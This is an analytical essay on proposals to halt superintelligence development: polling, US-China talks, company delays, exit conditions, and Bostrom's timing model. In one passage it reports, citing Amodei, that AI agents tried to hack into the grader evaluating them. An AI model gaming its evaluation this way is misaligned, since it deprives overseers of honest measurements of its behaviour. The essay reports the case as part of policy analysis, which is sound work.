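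Americans are worried about AI and appear more worried than they were two years ago, though pollsters ask different questions, so their figures don't form a trend. AP-NORC found that majorities in both parties say AI is developing too fast. Agreement between the parties matters because a treaty would have to survive changes of government.

Someone who says that AI is developing too fast supports slowing it down at most, and might want companies to take twice as long but still build superintelligence. Only the Future of Life Institute's question comes close to describing a halt. The result is encouraging for supporters of a halt, but the institute campaigns for a ban, and the 64% includes both people who would never build superhuman AI and people who are waiting for proof that it is safe. Many in the second group may expect that proof fairly soon.

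None of these questions included the drawbacks of a halt. People might answer differently if told that a halt could delay new medicines, hurt their pension funds or need inspectors from China. They might also answer differently if told that China had agreed to stop too, so it isn't obvious whether a fuller question would raise or lower support.

Politicians also respond to how much voters care about an issue. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, around 1% named AI. That share may well have grown after the incidents of 2026. But a government can ignore a large majority for a long time if few people in that majority vote on the issue, as campaigners on many other subjects have found. The polls are better evidence that American voters would tolerate a halt, and perhaps welcome one, than that they will force their government to negotiate it.

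### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War telephone hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other.

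The American name for these talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading, because the talks are about AI in general and not specifically the systems that a halt would forbid. President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told his government to say "super intelligence" instead. The White House said that China had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government's own statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, calls the talks the "AI Dialogue".

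Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led much of the American side of the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, he said he hoped the two governments would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It also reports that Trump, when he agreed to the alert system in September, said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

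Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. This restricts how armed forces use AI, but not what companies build. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer approved a machine's decision or just watched it happen.

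AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, in the same interview, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is US officials' main objection to any slowdown, but it is an argument against the US stopping alone. A halt that bound both countries would also leave Chinese models less dangerous than they would otherwise become.

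Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and that the United States would not let regulation stifle it (Prokerala, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Someone who believes this has no reason to want a halt, even if inspectors could verify it perfectly. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed that same day on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. If that is accurate, the guardrails must be very modest to be consistent with Trump's public remarks.

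Xi has sounded more willing. In Washington he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a similar contrast between the two leaders in Shenzhen. But a leader can call for human control without offering to give anything up, and China would lose less from a slowdown because it is behind in the race. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts thought modest steps were possible but substantial cooperation was unlikely anytime soon, because both governments see AI as central to their economic and military rivalry.

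MIRI's researchers propose reaching a full agreement to halt in stages, starting with modest measures to increase transparency and build confidence, as governments often did in arms control. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods would fit that first stage. They make a later halt slightly more feasible, because officials who have shared bad news through the channel will have some experience of trusting each other. But they don't show that either government intends to go further.

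### Beijing's response to a slowdown

China's reaction to a proposal to pace AI development gives some idea of what it would reject. In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. AI companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. He also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

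China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan reports the remark in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) and points out that the ministry was treating an executive's personal essay as American policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead while admitting that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

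Amodei could reply that export controls give democratic countries enough of a lead to be careful, which is much the same as Aschenbrenner's argument for racing. But Xiang's complaint describes the plan fairly. A government will naturally object to a slowdown designed to leave it further behind, so its objection is weak evidence about how it would respond to an equal halt. No one who could offer China an equal halt has done so.

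Export controls also complicate verification. MIRI wants them for countries outside the coalition, which it wants China to jointly lead, but the United States uses them against China and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to track a second supply chain, and the United States will have lost one of the main things it could offer in return for a halt.

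### What AI companies have promised

On 29 September the leading American AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deliberately light, one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", so there is no legal penalty for breaking it. The document refers vaguely to possible future laws.

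The accord is about checking models, and companies can comply with it while developing AI as fast as they like. Even so, evaluators who work inside companies could be useful in a halt. They would know what a large training run looks like, and governments could give them the power to report one.

Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would go further, including speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since rules that are expensive to follow tend to favour big companies. But a halt is harder to explain that way, because a company that could not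 build its next model would lose what its investors are paying for.

Some companies have slowed down without waiting for a law. Sam Altman scaled back OpenAI's development in September and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

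The delay shows that a leading company can put off its most important project for safety, less than two weeks after going public. That counts against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. But the delay only slows development, because the company still plans to train the model later.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which means about 95% of the delay would be lost. The exact figure depends on the forecasters' model, but there are good reasons to expect a large loss. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so its researchers can start the large training run with better methods. Other companies keep training on their own schedules. A delay that bound every company and covered research as well as training would lose much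 less, but no company can impose that on its competitors.

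## Whether a halt solves the problem or postpones it

Anthropic plans to train its next model in January, so its delay has an end date. A longer halt would usually last until a condition is met, most often that someone can show superintelligence to be safe. This gives people who set AI apart from other risks their best defence. They can accept that not building superintelligence would prevent a catastrophe, but argue that a halt only postpones the technical problem, because people will want to build superintelligence one day and will then need the knowledge they lack now.

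### What would end a halt

An *exit condition* is what must be true before people lift a halt. The statement that Hinton signed in October 2025 sets two exit conditions for its prohibition on superintelligence. Most scientists must agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

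The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause requested in the 2023 letter. The text allows both readings because it sets conditions that must be met before the prohibition can end, but doesn't require it to end once they are met. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, said there was "simply no need" to reach for superintelligence. Someone who thinks that can sign without expecting the conditions ever to be met.

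On Russell's reading, the defence is right that the technical problem comes back. When he signed, Yoshua Bengio said that scientists must work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and nobody could honestly lift the prohibition without something like that.

But public buy-in is a political condition, and a proof of safety might not produce it. Even the scientific condition depends partly on how developers behave, since scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely. If scientists found a safe method that was slow and expensive, and expected companies to skip it, the condition would not be met.

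### Halting for decades or for good

MIRI's draft agreement could last for decades, or as long as researchers need to solve the critical problems of alignment. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty with no end date, still seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses might help people through the transition. So even these campaigners expect somebody to solve alignment eventually.

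In an essay for Wired (2000) about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, the computer scientist Bill Joy considered technical defences against each and rejected them because he thought they were either unachievable in time or as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He named no discovery that would make it safe to resume.

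| Proposal | Length | What would end it | Whether alignment has to be solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Six months | The date | No |
| Statement of October 2025 | Open | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Yes, to end it |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Potentially decades | Solutions to the critical alignment problems | Yes, to end it |
| Joy's relinquishment | For good | Nothing | No |

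The defence works for the 2025 statement and for MIRI's agreement. It works even better against a six-month pause, which would have ended whether or not anyone had learned anything. It fails against Joy's proposal, because people who never build a technology don't have to make it safe. They must give up its benefits permanently, which Joy accepted. He thought people should not pursue even near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction.

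For the proposals with an exit condition, people need alignment only to end the halt, not to be protected by it. If researchers never succeed and governments keep the halt going, nobody builds a superintelligence. If governments agreed to stop burning coal until engineers could capture all the carbon dioxide, that agreement would also have a technical exit condition. But it would protect the climate from the day it started, and hardly anyone would say it had turned climate change into an engineering problem.

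### What people gain while a halt lasts

A halt that failed after thirty years would still have given everyone thirty more years. Doctors count a treatment that adds thirty years to a patient's life as a success, although the patient eventually dies. Nuclear abolition counts as the remedy for nuclear war, although it would also need constant upkeep and, unlike a halt, has no condition under which that upkeep could end.

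A halt would also change who works on alignment and under what pressure. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, writes that developing AI safely depends on progress in safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risks, and restraint. Restraint gives people time for the other two, and at present they have little. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company in that position has to choose safety work it can finish quickly. Under a general halt, its researchers could spend years on a problem, start again if the first approach failed, and publish without worrying that a competitor would gain from it.

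More people might also work on alignment during a halt. A commenter on the same post notes that Anthropic is already moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. But a halt could also shrink the field, because AI companies employ many alignment researchers and would have less reason to pay for their work if they couldn't build their next models. Governments that wanted to use the halt for alignment research would probably have to fund it themselves.

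### Whether there would be anything to study

Amodei argues that extra time helps only if researchers have something to study, and that they could learn little from the models of 2023, which could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He adds that society needs time to deliberate about how people use AI, which is relevant to the 2025 statement's condition of public support.

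This is a good argument against the pause proposed in 2023, but not obviously one against a halt now. Companies that stopped training new models would still have their existing ones, and researchers have much to learn from those. After some years, they might exhaust what these models can teach them and need more capable ones. But researchers will always learn more about future models from next year's models than from this year's, so anyone who consistently delays a halt for this reason will never stop before the dangerous system exists.

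Bostrom more or less accepts that conclusion. He expects a "safety windfall" when researchers first have a system capable of AGI, with weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

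His plan assumes that the danger begins when developers launch the system, and that they can study it safely until then. The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to doubt this. According to Amodei, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack into the grader evaluating them, so a system can start causing harm while people are still measuring it. A late pause also depends on competitors waiting. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. The two countries would have to prepare the inspections well in advance.

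Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the time to stop is now. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He says that Amodei proposed slowing to about 50 in his September essay and to about 85 in his November one, but that the driver needs to stop. The comparison is fair about the risk of driving on. However, fog clears by itself, while people will stay ignorant about alignment unless they do the research, so a more accurate comparison would have the passengers get out and walk ahead to look for the edge.

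How long they would need is disputed. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an AI Futures Project forecast that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The waiting period alone would therefore probably not provide even one extra year.

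Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He aims to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, which is the same exit condition as in most other plans.

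### Unused chips and ideas

Some critics think a halt could make the eventual arrival of superintelligence more dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody trained frontier models, developers could use all the improvements at once when the halt ended. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. AI might then advance explosively in a world that had no chance to adapt to intermediate systems. In the extreme case, a halt would last until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, and then nobody could govern it.

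The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. At the threefold yearly progress in algorithms that MIRI cites, ten years would cut the computing needed for a given system by a factor of about 59,000. If limits on research slowed progress to 1.3-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, the factor after ten years would be about 14, which developers normally achieve in under two and a half years. A jump of that size is still unwelcome, but a halt that restrains both research and training causes far less trouble when it ends than one that restrains training alone. This is an important reason for the research limits in MIRI's draft, even though they are hard to enforce.

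A halt also does not have to end all at once. Governments could raise the permitted size of training runs in steps and test the resulting models before each new step, which would spread the jump in capability over several years. And if they lifted the halt because its exit condition had been met, developers would at least know how to build the more powerful systems safely.

The main danger is that a halt collapses because of a war, a change of government or the discovery of cheating. Developers would then rush to use everything they had saved up, with no time to proceed gradually and possibly no method of alignment. The objection is therefore strong against a halt that governments are unlikely to maintain, and against a short one that ends on a fixed date while research continues. It is weaker against a durable halt that ends when a set condition is met.

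### A halt that nobody lifts

Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent. Officials might keep putting off superintelligence, as a swimmer puts off getting into cold water. The people in charge might usually be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting another decade would always suit them. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay if many countries were free to build, but a single international body with wide discretion might well allow it. A campaign that stigmatised the idea of superintelligence would make endless delay more likely than a narrow technical decision would.

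In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), Katja Grace finds the fear of an extremely long halt hard to understand. She judges the risk to be low because, if superintelligence is so great, "you're probably not going to forget about it". She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

The history of restraint mostly supports the view that a halt postpones the problem, since the well-documented pauses lasted about fifty years and there are few possible examples of much longer ones. But a fifty-year halt would last the rest of most sixty-year-olds' lives. Whether that should count against a halt depends on how much weight to give people alive today compared with future generations.

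### The people who would die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might eventually prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. The patient may die during surgery, but will certainly die before long without it.

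His simplest calculation considers only people alive now and asks how to maximise their average remaining lifespan. Without superintelligence, he takes this to be about 40 years. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly risk of death is so low that it would correspond to a lifespan of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone, then launching now beats never launching when

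(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if the danger falls with time. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe today, and suppose research reduces it by a fraction *g* each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), and yearly death rates of *m*₀ = 1/40 before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it, the best delay is

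*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no delay at all if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 1.9 years |

When research is very fast, a short wait is enough. When it is very slow, waiting achieves little, so in the model it is better to go ahead unless the danger is very high. The best delay is longest when the speed of research is between these extremes.

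The formula also implies that, with the risk falling 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk is down to about 19%. That is almost a one in five chance of killing everyone, which is still very far from a scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe. The threshold follows from treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Allowing for this reluctance makes the recommended waits longer, as does giving less weight to the distant future. Assuming that life after superintelligence would be better as well as longer usually makes them shorter.

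The calculation also ignores how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader inferred that the model would approve of killing nearly 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom could answer that a risk everyone shares is fairer than sacrificing most people to benefit a few. That seems right, but it means average lifespan can't be all that matters. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for haste "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Someone replying in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepts that people have other wishes too, such as that the world should not end.

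Bostrom says the paper does not settle the best timing overall, because it leaves out future generations. Including them changes the answer greatly. If civilisation could last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point adds ten million years in expectation, and a delay of a few decades is trivial by comparison. He similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

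### A twenty-year halt

Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. If these have a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilisation, the chance over a 20-year halt is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.

Now suppose that superintelligence built today would have an 80% chance of being safe, and that 20 years of research during a halt would raise this to 90%. With the halt, the chance of surviving both the other dangers and superintelligence is 0.98 × 90%, or about 88%. Without it, the chance is 80%, on the assumption, which favors building now, that a safe superintelligence would end the other dangers immediately. The halt would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of a safe outcome only to 82%.

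Higher background risks change this:

| Yearly risk from other causes | Risk over 20 years | Chance of safety needed after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 18% | 98% |

At 1% a year, the halt would have to make superintelligence almost perfectly safe to be worth it. That figure is more plausible than it may look because, as Bostrom points out, AI just short of the danger level could help people make biological weapons or destabilise governments, and a halt would leave the world living with such systems for longer. That risk is another reason to stop well below the danger level.

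The halt is not worthwhile for someone who already puts the chance of safety above 98%, because even raising it to 100% would not make up for the other dangers. It is also not worthwhile if the 20 years bring no progress, or if the halt collapses and leaves development to more careless people.

The result reverses again if only the lifespans of people now alive count. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 39% of them would die of ordinary causes during the 20 years. Launching today with an 80% chance of safety gives them an average of 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years. Waiting for a 90% chance gives them about 780, and waiting for certainty gives 865. But the advantage of launching today depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would extend the average remaining lifespan only from 40 years to 60, the two options are nearly equal, with 48 years for launching today and 48.5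 for waiting for a 90% chance.

Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should wait much longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off danger of launching AGI with the dangers that build up while waiting. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage gain in safety has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and other dangers add 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is just under 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's formula for existing people gives a wait of eight months.

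Researchers could therefore agree on how safe a system was and still disagree by decades about when to lift a halt. Alignment research can reduce the risk and help people measure it, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept on everyone's behalf.
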